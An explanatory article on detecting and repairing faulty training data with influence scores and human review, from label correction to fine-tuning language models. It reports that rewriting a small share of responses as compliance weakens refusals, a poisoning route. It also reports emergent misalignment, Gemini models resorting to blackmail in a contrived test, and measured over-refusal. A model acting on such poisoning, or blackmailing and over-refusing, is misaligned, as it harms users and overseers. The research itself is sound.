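| Old image labelled "9" | P("9") | Gap | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neat nine | 0.95 | 0.05 | 30 | 1.2 |
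| A four with a closed top | 0.70 | 0.30 | 40 | 9.6 |
| An ink blot | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5 | 3.6 |

The neat nine scores low because the model already fits it, and the ink blot scores low because it has little in common with the new image. CINCER shows the annotator the two fours with closed tops. She keeps the new image's label and changes the old image's label from "9" to "4". If both images had really been nines, she would have changed the new label instead.

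The influence estimate also shows why relabelling the old image changes the prediction more than deleting it. Deleting it would remove a pull of 0.30 towards "9" and raise the probability of "4" for the new image by 0.20 × 9.6/100, to about 0.22. Relabelling it would remove the same pull and add a pull of 0.70 towards "4". The total change of 1.0 is more than three times as large as the change from deleting, and would raise the probability to about 0.26.

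### What the experiments found

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets: census records, breast cancer cases, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They corrupted 20 per cent of the training labels at random. Each run started from 100 examples, or 500 for the newsgroup posts, with the same share of wrong labels. They set the threshold τ to 0.2. They compared CINCER with skeptical learning, which shows no counter-example, and with a version that deletes the counter-example whenever the annotator confirms the new label.

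CINCER cleaned between 33 and 80 per cent more labels than these alternatives. It found about 75 per cent of the wrong labels, against about 50 per cent for the other methods, with a similar number of questions (about 37 on the digits, for example). Teso and colleagues report in their supplement that more than 30 per cent of the labels CINCER cleaned belonged to old examples, and that only about 5 per cent of its questions involved no wrong label.

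The models also made better predictions, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it finds). The researchers published these scores only as curves. The scale runs from about 0.36 to 0.40 for the newsgroup posts and from about 0.70 to 0.75 for the census records, so any gain there is at most a few hundredths. For the digits it runs from about 0.60 to 0.80, which leaves room for a larger gain. CINCER also had higher F1 scores than the version that deletes counter-examples, which fits the arithmetic of the two fours.

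In a separate test, the researchers counted how many of the five or ten highest-scoring counter-examples had wrong labels. The Fisher matrix generally did better than Koh and Liang's step-by-step approximation, which did not noticeably improve with a hundred times as many steps. The full Fisher matrix was best, with Top Fisher close behind. The scale of the charts stops at about 0.4, so even the best method's top candidates mostly had correct labels. A correctly labelled counter-example is still useful because it can show the annotator that the new label is wrong.

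No human annotators took part in these experiments. The researchers had corrupted the labels themselves, so a program could answer every question using the original labels. The noise rate was realistic for at least some uses. In slides about the method, Teso and colleagues cite a study in which people reported their location and means of transport. About half of the users gave wrong answers 10 to 25 per cent of the time, and another 27 per cent did so at least a quarter of the time.

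### When the annotator is also wrong

A wrong answer can do more damage in CINCER than in skeptical learning, because it may overwrite a correct old label. In the closest test, a 2020 simulation by Bontempelli and colleagues, the annotator answered challenges wrongly 10 or 40 per cent of the time, and the results were not substantially different from those with perfect answers. But the simulated annotator always stood by a correct label when the model challenged it. A real person might give way, especially after seeing an old example that seems to support the model.

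Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, tried skeptical learning with students at the University of Trento. An app asked the students for their location every half hour, and for two weeks it sent challenges at seven each evening. On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered. Students accepted the model's label in 25 per cent of their answers to the challenges. When they rejected it, they repeated their original label 80 per cent of the time.

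On average, the challenges did not improve the model's F1 score compared with a version that made no challenges. The students may have made few mistakes, as location is an easy question. But the researchers could not fully rule out that students insisted on wrong answers, because they computed the F1 score using the students' own labels as the truth, so those answers would have counted as right. The app did not show counter-examples. The researchers mention them as a way to deal with mistakes from the first week, when the software accepts every answer, but did not test this.

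The same problem comes up when people help software learn which of a program's results are correct. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) proposes a method for isolating the test cases a person has mislabelled, since these mistakes also lead to worse automatic repairs of the program.

### When many labels are wrong in the same way

Random mistakes are relatively easy to detect because the correct examples around them outnumber them. But if an annotator labels every four with a closed top "9", the model learns to do the same. The next such four labelled "9" then has a margin of zero, so CINCER doesn't question it. CINCER can detect the problem only when someone labels one of these fours correctly. It then shows the annotator a single mislabelled four from the training set, and correcting that one leaves all the others mislabelled. Teso and colleagues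 acknowledge that systematic noise affects whole groups of examples, and they suggest measuring the influence of groups and correcting several counter-examples at once.

Influence scores can find labels that are wrong in one direction when most labels in the class are still correct. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) took a set of images of fours and nines and relabelled 20 per cent of the nines as "4". They then scored each training image by its average influence on the loss of the misclassified test images. At one threshold, the scores identified almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. When they changed 20 per cent of the positive labels for one disease to negative in a set of chest X-rays, the scores separated wrong labels from correct ones much less clearly. The method also needs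 a correctly labelled test set, because test labels with the same bias would reveal fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Detecting wrong labels without a counter-example

Confident learning, a widely used method for finding wrong labels, searches a whole dataset at once. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels of each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has seen the labels it is checking. For each class j, they set a threshold:

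tⱼ = average of P(j | x) over the examples labelled j

If an example has the label i but its probability for another class j reaches tⱼ, the method counts it as a mislabelled j. If several classes reach their thresholds, it picks the most probable one. Suppose images labelled "9" get an average probability of 0.85 for "9", so that the threshold for "9" is 0.85. An image labelled "4" with a probability of 0.88 for "9" then counts as a mislabelled nine, while the four with a closed top, at 0.80, does not. The thresholds adjust for classes about which the model is generally over- or underconfident. From the counts for all pairs of classes, the method estimates how many examples of each class carry the label of another, such as fours labelled "9", and uses these estimates to decide how many examples to flag.

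Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It can account for leopards being mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but not for fours with closed tops being mislabelled more often than other fours. It also doesn't show a reviewer which old training examples made a flagged label look wrong, so the reviewer can fix that label but doesn't know which old examples to correct.

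Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check the labels that confident learning flagged in ten well-known datasets. Five online workers compared each example with typical members of the two classes in question. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied from 275 of 307 in a set of audio clips to 15 of 100 in the handwritten digits. CINCER's rate of useless questions was 5 per cent with 20 per cent planted errors, and would probably be much higher on data as clean as the original digits.

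Many of the false alarms were unusual but correct examples. One photograph, labelled as an aeroplane, showed the runway from inside the cockpit. Another showed a small part of an old sewing machine. In CINCER, such an image leads to a question, and the annotator should leave both its label and the counter-example's label unchanged. The counter-example may help, because an ordinary photograph of a runway would show why the model flagged the cockpit view. Teso and colleagues did not test this case separately.

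A label can be correct even when many models all disagree with it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, looked at ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Human relabellers reached a clear verdict on 1,833 of them, and 61 per cent of those had a wrong label. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could reasonably have named a different one. Deleting all of these images would have removed hundreds of correctly labelled, informative examples.

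### Label cleaning in 2025 and 2026

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors, including confident learning, on images and tables with artificial and real label errors. No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averages the model's probabilities over all of training, then compares the given label with the most probable alternative. CINCER's margin makes a similar comparison at a single moment. Pickler et al. assumed that a specialist would correct every flagged label perfectly, so their ranking doesn't account for annotator mistakes.

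Other recent work tries to reduce the human effort. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs no hand-set threshold. It found at least 98 per cent of the wrong labels in a 100-class version of ImageNet when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, though the errors were again random. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) leaves out the person altogether. Its system, Relabeler, estimates the most probable correct label from the input and the existing label. This saves work on easy cases, but no person checks whether the model has learned a class wrongly.

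*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent relabelling project, in which seven trained annotators decided the labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with suggestions from several models. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. In 2021, Northcutt and his co-authors had confirmed errors in just under 6 per cent of the same labels, but people checked only the 5,440 images that confident learning had flagged. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the later project also revised the definitions of some classes, but the difference suggests that people who check only flagged examples will miss many wrong labels.

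The annotators also had to keep changing their rules as they found new borderline cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and adopted the model's suggestion, at least in part, about half the time.

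## Deleting, reweighting or rewriting the examples found

Once software has found the training examples behind a fault, a person can delete them, give them more or less weight, or rewrite them. Each choice changes the training loss differently.

Let S be the set of examples found. Deletion and reweighting both multiply their loss terms by a number α:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ Σ ℓ(z, θ) over z outside S + α · Σ ℓ(z, θ) over z in S ]

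Ordinary training has α = 1. Deletion sets α to 0, and α = 2 counts each example in S twice. Rewriting leaves all the weights at 1 and replaces each z in S with a new version z′:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ Σ ℓ(z, θ) over z outside S + Σ ℓ(z′, θ) over z in S ]

Relabelling, as in CINCER, is a simple kind of rewriting. In supervised fine-tuning, where a language model trains on prompts paired with desired responses, rewriting usually means keeping the prompt and writing a new response.

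An influence score predicts the effect of a small change in an example's weight, α. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts that deleting the 10 lowers the mean by 1.5, but the true fall is 2. It predicts that counting the 10 twice raises the mean by 1.5, but the true rise is 1.2. Both predictions have the right sign and roughly the right size.

But the score can't predict what rewriting will do, because that depends on the replacement. Changing the 10 to a 2 lowers the mean from 4 to 2, and changing it to a 12 raises the mean to 4.5. The influence of the 10 is 6 in both cases. A prediction needs the influence of the new example as well:

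predicted change = (influence of z′ − influence of z) / n

The influence of a 2 is −2, so the estimated change is (−2 − 6)/4 = −2. The estimate is exact because replacing a number leaves the curvature unchanged. Since the change depends on the new example as well as the old one, a high score for the old example is only a hint about where to rewrite. The hint is useful if examples that strongly influence a behaviour in one direction can be rewritten to influence it strongly in the other, which has to be tested by retraining.

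### Letting a person set the weights

Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, used human judgement to decide how much weight to give influential examples. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second. They trained BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

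Models trained on MNLI tend to learn the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This fails when the first sentence is "The professors advised the judge" and the second is "The judge advised the professors". A test set called HANS contains thousands of pairs with this overlap, half of them entailments and half not. BERT got at least 99 per cent of the entailments right and at most 6 per cent of the others. As with the wolves in snow, the problem was that too few training examples contradicted the shortcut, not that the labels were wrong.

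HILDIF works as follows:

1. The researchers choose five sentence pairs from the validation set, which they call anchor points.
2. For each anchor point, the software finds the 10 or 20 training pairs that would most reduce the model's loss on it if they counted more.
3. A person rates how similar each training pair is to the anchor point, from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("very similar"). Two pairs are similar if they share the same shortcut.
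4. The software makes ten new versions of the training pair for each point of the rating. It swaps words for synonyms, or translates the sentences into another language and back. The label stays the same.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the new versions.

Teso and colleagues describe the person's job as checking whether an example's level of influence is justified, but the person was actually asked a narrower question about similarity. A training pair rated "very different" still gets ten new versions, and one rated "very similar" gets fifty, so the person can change the balance between influential examples but can't reject any of them.

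The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, with 20 training pairs per anchor point. The columns cover the three kinds of shortcut in HANS, where the second sentence of a pair reuses words from the first in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical unit. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Set-up | Any order | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
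|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Random anchor points, no ratings | 2.4 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| Random anchor points, with ratings | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Handpicked anchor points, no ratings | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Handpicked anchor points, with ratings | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |

The ratings made a large difference only when the researchers picked anchor points that showed the shortcut. With random anchor points, most of the training pairs were hard to compare, because they fitted several shortcuts or none. So the person had to know what was wrong with the model before the software could help much. The runs without ratings used the maximum of fifty versions of every training pair, so more training data doesn't explain the gain from ratings.

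Accuracy on the entailments fell by up to eight points, but five anchor points were enough to raise accuracy over all of HANS from 51 to 61 per cent. The model still did worse than guessing on the pairs that were not entailments. One expert gave all the ratings, so the study doesn't measure how well other people would do.

HILDIF does seem to have needed human feedback. *FastIF* (2020), which supplied its method for estimating influence quickly, had reported a gain of 2.5 per cent on HANS from fine-tuning on influential examples without any ratings. But when Zylberajch and colleagues tried this with five random anchor points and no new versions of the examples, accuracy barely changed.

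### Deleting the top of the list

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove a language model's habits by deleting the fine-tuning examples behind them. They started with a version of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that had finished its general training but could not yet act reliably as an assistant. To save time, they used about 25,000 examples, 1 per cent of the published fine-tuning data, and trained only a small set of added parameters.

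They chose seven habits that were stronger after fine-tuning. The model used more bold type, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical theories, leaned liberal, took positions friendly to the Chinese government, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the training examples with several methods:

- EK-FAC influence scores
- comparisons of the model's activations
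- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations
- a judge, which is another language model that reads each example and scores it.

They then deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent, retrained, and asked the new model 100 questions about the habit. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen examples.

For most habits, the chosen deletions worked no better than random ones. For instance, only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 10 per cent of the data, chosen to remove this habit, did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deletion clearly reduced only one habit, refusal. The probe also seemed to work for ethical theories, but the retrained model had hardly learned to be an assistant and scored like the original model on every other habit.

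The ranking methods were useful in some cases. Rosser and Lee also tested them on emergent misalignment. To produce it, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
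| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples and removed the behaviour completely. EK-FAC did little better than chance. The test used about 800 answers per model, so the gap between EK-FAC and random deletion is about 14 answers and could be noise. EK-FAC deleted more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so it seems to have missed the examples that contributed most to it.

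### Why habits survive deletion

Unlike the financial advice, the habits of an ordinary assistant may have no obvious source. When Rosser and Lee retrained their model only on coding problems, it still presented both sides of a question and leaned liberal. It also used bold type and validated feelings, though these effects were weaker, and it did not refuse more often.

Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned several assistant characters before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings out one of them, along with its habits. OLMo's earlier training included a stage of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with plenty of instruction-following text, some of it from the same source as the later fine-tuning data. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay," also moved most of its habits towards those of the fine-tuned model,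 though again not refusal. The model began to refuse when the researchers added the top refusal examples to the coding problems, so this habit apparently did come from particular examples.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may teach the habits through tiny contributions from nearly every example, which would also explain why deleting a quarter of the data failed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated some tests on a version of OLMo from before the training stage that included instruction-following text. Deletion worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings. This supports the idea that the earlier training had supplied part of the habit, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

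The researchers fine-tuned their model on so little data that it gave a usable answer as an assistant 49 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for the published version of OLMo. Some changes in the habit scores may therefore reflect how well each retrained model had learned to be an assistant. The habits might be easier or harder to remove from a better assistant.

Readers raised other objections in the comments. One thought the title misleading, and the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to filtering data before pretraining. Another disputed a test in which the researchers removed the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data and found that the model still used bold just as often. This reader quickly repeated the test with an AI model's help and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce the model's use of it. According to this reader, the researchers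 had changed only the coding examples. The reader also found bold type in 69 per cent of the original model's answers, while the researchers had measured 29 per cent. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, so it is unclear who is right about bold type. The results for the other six habits don't depend on that test.

### Penalising a few tokens instead

Toxic language has more obvious sources in the data, but deleting the most influential documents did little to reduce it either. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of web text. They scored every training document by its average influence on a set of toxic sentences, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10 per cent of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half lowered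 it by 33 per cent but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Part of the problem was that documents with high scores often contained many common words and punctuation marks, which help a model write any sentence, including toxic ones. A long document can also contain one insult among a thousand harmless words. A single score for the whole document can easily miss the insult, and deleting the document throws away the rest.

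IF-Guide, which Coalson and colleagues developed in response, changes the scores in two ways. It subtracts a token's influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones, so that the influence of common words largely cancels out. It also scores each token separately, which is possible because the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. It then ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high the scores are. It works down this list, selecting the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, until it has 2 per cent of the training data.

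These tokens stay in the training data, but their part of the loss changes sign:

loss = −Σ log p(token) over ordinary tokens + λ · Σ log p(token) over selected tokens

Here p is the probability the model gives a token. With λ = 1, this amounts to setting α to −1 for the selected tokens. Deletion only stops rewarding the model for predicting an insult, while a negative weight penalizes it for doing so. The model can still use the insult as context for the words that follow.

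The researchers gave each model prompts from a standard toxicity test, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, ordinary training | 56.0% | 25.8 |
| Pythia 160M, flagged documents deleted | 30.4% | 25.6 |
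| Pythia 160M, IF-Guide | 5.4% | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary training | 59.3% | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, flagged documents deleted | 35.0% | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IF-Guide | 8.5% | 23.0 |

For the rows with deleted documents, the researchers used a toxicity classifier to select documents and replaced them with clean text. This worked better than deleting documents by influence and did not worsen perplexity. Deletion can therefore reduce toxicity when the documents are selected well. Similarly, the judge could find risky financial advice that EK-FAC missed. However, the classifier had an advantage because it was also used to grade the results.

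IF-Guide reduced toxicity much further, but it made the larger model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to their small training set and expect the decline to be smaller at a realistic scale. Their other experiments offer some support for this. When they applied the same penalty while fine-tuning already pretrained models, toxicity fell by a similar factor and perplexity rose by at most 0.5 per cent.

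IF-Guide also used this classifier to select the toxic sentences from which it computed its scores, so the models may partly have learned to avoid only what this classifier labels as toxic. The improvement was smaller when measured with a second classifier, trained to recognise subtler insults and stereotypes. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56 to 23 per cent.

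The penalty alone may not explain the gap between IF-Guide and the failed deletions, because IF-Guide also used different scores and a different unit of selection. The comparison does show that a correction can be too coarse. An annotator who can only accept or delete whole documents would have to delete a good article to remove one sentence.

Nobody reviewed the selected tokens, and doing so would be hard because there are 20 million of them (two per cent of a billion). Every score depends on the toxic and harmless reference sentences, which a person could review more easily because there are only about 10,000 toxic ones.

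### Where deletion kept knowledge out

Deletion has worked best at keeping a model from learning dangerous facts. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full training data and the others on versions with text about biological threats removed. O'Brien, one of the researchers, reports that the filtered models did little better than random guessing on tests of this knowledge and that their general abilities did not suffer noticeably.

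The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of papers about biological risks. This was a demanding check because the test questions came from the same papers. All the models improved, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the ordinary one. EleutherAI calls this tamper resistance and doesn't expect it to hold against someone with unlimited good data.

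This result doesn't contradict the failure on OLMo's habits. The filters removed the text before the models had learned from it, while OLMo had probably picked up many of its habits before fine-tuning began. Facts also differ from habits, because a model that has read no virology papers can't recover their contents from coding problems but can easily pick up an assistant's manner from those problems. The filters also removed a whole topic by its content, so they didn't have to identify the few documents that caused a particular answer.

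Filtering may not work as well for other models. A reader of O'Brien's thread argued that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent, since a smarter one could work out much of the missing biology from the chemistry and biology it does know. O'Brien notes that Anthropic found similar benefits from filtering but OpenAI reported negative results, and he wants tests across a range of model sizes. A model that can search the web could also look up facts its developers filtered out of its training data.

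Deletion may also remove examples that a model needs to recognise a harmful request. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on text with less toxicity produced less of it but were harder to train to respond well to toxic prompts. In the paper's own experiments on dangerous knowledge, however, models trained with individual tokens filtered out learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model did. Whether deletion hinders later training therefore seems to depend on what is deleted.

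### Rewriting the same examples

The experiments so far differ in their data, models and selection methods, so deletion and rewriting are hard to compare. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares them on the same examples. Its goal was to get models to abstain, or decline to answer, when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise.

They fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to estimate how each example affected the probability of suitable refusals to 300 unanswerable questions, then took 1,600 examples, or 2.5 per cent of the data, from each end of the ranking. In one example near the top, which should strengthen abstention, a user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that she was fictional. In one near the bottom, a user asked whether two pieces of music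 were similar or whether the model didn't know them, and the response confidently compared them.

The researchers tried four changes on each group. They deleted the examples, counted them twice, replaced the responses with refusals, or replaced them with statements of willingness to help. They made the same changes to random examples and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

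Deleting examples and counting them twice had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other values of α or changing more examples did not help. Replacing responses with refusals worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained when it should have.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
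|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Random examples were given the same kind of refusals, so the extra gain must come from which examples were chosen. In three of the four models, the largest gain came from rewriting examples at the bottom of the ranking, whose original responses had trained the model to answer too readily. When the researchers recomputed the influence of these examples with their new responses, it had changed sign. Examples that had discouraged abstention now encouraged it, whereas deletion only removed them.

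The researchers also tried choosing examples whose activations most resembled those of unanswerable questions. Turning these into refusals helped little, probably because many of them were refusals already. Influence scores were better at finding examples that were related to the behaviour and still had something to correct. A ranking by influence score computed on the smallest model was also clearly better than chance for the other three, so reusing it could save a lot of computation.

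Most of the gain was on the two kinds of question used to compute the scores, so the models did not simply refuse everything. Random rewriting affected a wider range of questions. But some of the new refusals were mistakes. For the 7-billion-parameter model with the bottom examples rewritten, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77 to 68 per cent.

### The cost in refusals

The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The first two columns below measure how well the model resists harmful prompts, including attempts to talk it out of refusing. XSTest measures exaggerated caution, such as refusing a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. Higher scores are better in every column.

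| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Top examples rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Bottom examples rewritten as refusals | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Top examples rewritten as compliance | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Random examples rewritten as compliance | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
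| Bottom examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| Top examples counted twice | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |

Rewriting the top examples as refusals improved resistance on both tests, though only slightly on HarmBench, and halved the XSTest score. The researchers interpret the XSTest drop as over-refusal and conclude that the method needs refinement before anyone uses it for safety. They suspect that the 300 harmful prompts used for the influence scores were too varied to isolate the right kind of refusal. However, rewriting the top examples as compliance lowered the XSTest score just as much, so the score does not measure only over-refusal here.

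Weakening refusals was far easier than strengthening them. Replacing 2.5 per cent of the responses with cheerful agreement cut the WildJailbreak score by more than half. Choosing the examples at random worked almost as well as choosing those with the top influence scores, so an attacker with access to the training data would hardly need the scores. The choice of examples mattered more on HarmBench.

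Software rather than a person rewrote these responses, drawing from fixed pools of 80 refusals for unanswerable questions, 100 refusals for harmful requests and 20 statements of compliance. The refusals had to fit any prompt, and the software used them whether or not the prompt deserved one, which may have added to the over-refusal. An annotator could have skipped the harmless prompts, or written a response explaining what was wrong with a particular question. Nobody has yet tested whether this would keep the gains and avoid the over-refusal. Templates also work only when the right response is roughly the same for every prompt. They would not help with a model that gives bad medical advice, where each example needs its own correction.

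### Swapping a response and dropping its prompt

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar difference between deletion and rewriting without using influence scores. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), they studied three odd traits of their Gemini models. The models sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, used blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told them they were wrong.

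The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on two sets of responses to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model acquired the confusion about dates and the tendency to blackmail when trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on OLMo's original responses, which came from other companies' models. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the responses, so the researchers studied only the other two traits further.

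To find the prompts that mattered, they picked out the 734 where one of the two responses mentioned a date and the 540 where one involved role-play. Using OLMo's responses for the date prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about dates. Doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. But when the researchers dropped these prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, both traits remained almost unchanged.

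This is probably because the other Gemini responses still showed the same traits more weakly, and nothing in the remaining data counteracted them. A replacement response shows the model what to do instead. It also keeps the mix of prompts the same, so the model still learns how to respond to kinds of prompts that deletion would remove from its training.

This may also help explain the disputed test on bold type. Removing the asterisks changes an example only slightly, and the result still looks like the work of an assistant that tends to use headings and lists. If bold type is part of a character the model already has, an edited response may need to show a different character as well as a different format. This explanation is a guess, and it assumes the original result holds up.

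Some researchers have tried to automate the correction itself. *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (2024) presents LANCET, which finds influential training examples and uses their ranking to adjust the model directly, without anyone rewriting a response. The paper reports that LANCET is effective compared with methods that rely on human corrections, so people may not need to make the corrections, though someone still has to decide which behaviour is wrong.

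## Finding and repairing data faults in large language models

*No Second Run* reports pretraining a language model on 10.5 trillion unique tokens of text and code. At 250 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need roughly 60,000 years to read it all without a break. Reading a sample finds common faults but tends to miss rare ones. If one document in 10,000 contains a leaked password, a random sample of 1,000 documents has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

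A team with too much training data to read can still search it, using the model's odd outputs to work out what to search for. In the husky example, a person noticed the fault and looked through the suspicious photographs. With trillions of tokens, agents (language models that can run code and use other tools) do most of this work, and people decide what to do about the results.

People also correct the data in much larger pieces. One corpus had 1,053 subsets averaging about 10 billion tokens each. Six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages produced them from raw web pages, documents and code. Changing one stage changes every document that passes through it.

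### From an odd output to a processing stage

The Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained this model, 801-30B-A3B, in three months. A full-length run takes hundreds of thousands of hours of GPU time, so they could not retrain from scratch after every correction. They first trained two pilot models, which they stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and used them to find faults before and during the main run. The loop for data faults works as follows:

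1. Agents read the model's responses to greetings and common questions and pick out recurring odd patterns.
2. They write a detector for each pattern and run it over all 1,053 subsets.
3. People decide which of the matching subsets to investigate first.
4. Agents trace those subsets back through the six pipelines and inspect the intermediate data at each stage, until they find the source or stage responsible.
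5. Agents propose a fix.
6. People approve the fix or send it back for revision.
7. The team applies the approved fix and evaluates the model again.

In one case, the prompt was just the word "deepseek", the name of an AI company. The model produced something that looked like a secret access key, then repeated the same block of network settings until it reached the length limit. Agents traced this to configuration files in the code data that an earlier stage had not cleaned properly. The team changed that stage to remove such content.

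In another case, a user asked for a dinner recommendation, but the model instead wrote a multiple-choice question beginning "Does this sentence make sense?" and answered it. One subset of an open question-and-answer collection contained a huge number of these machine-written questions, so the team tightened its filter for synthetic data.

In the last case, the prompt contained only the heading "New Example:", and the model wrote a series of nearly identical division problems, all with the same four-step solution. This time the fault was in the team's own pipeline for generating synthetic data. That pipeline's prompt produced examples that were too similar, so the team rewrote it to get more varied problems. This repair replaced bad data, while the other two mainly removed it.

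A person who checked one of these division problems would probably have found nothing wrong with it, much as every label in the set of wolves in snow was correct. The fault was in the number of similar problems. Finding it required counting matches across a subset, which software does easily.

The team found these sources by searching for text that resembled the output, without computing influence scores. This method is convincing when a model repeats a block of settings word for word, but like other searches by wording, it would probably work much less well for flattery or political bias. The team did not report how often each odd pattern appeared before and after its repair.

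### Why the benchmark gains don't measure the repairs

After 1 trillion tokens of training, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the main run. These gains can't be credited to the data repairs alone, because between the first pilot and the main run the team also cut the learning rate from 0.0027 to 0.0005, changed the training algorithm for some of the parameters, added new question-and-answer data and changed the proportions of web text, code, mathematics, books and papers.

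The team would have had to train two models that differed only in one repair to measure its effect, and each comparison takes weeks of GPU time. *No Second Run* therefore credits the gains to all the changes together. The benchmarks are also a poor test of these faults because they cover subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. None measures whether a model leaks an access key or answers a question about dinner.

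### What agents do and what people decide

People in this loop make only two kinds of decision, but each can affect billions of tokens. They rely on evidence that agents collect, so they are unlikely to catch a fault the agents missed.

When the pilot models began to write advertisements, the team traced this to advertisements and low-quality pages in the corpus and used classifiers to filter these more strictly. To build such a classifier, a researcher defines what it should detect, a strong language model labels a test set, and agents revise the labelling instructions to improve the results. The test set does catch bad revisions. The team published scores for three classifiers, and all three got worse in their second version before improving in the third. But the labels came from a language model, so a good score means only that the classifier agrees with that model, and a person might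 disagree with both.

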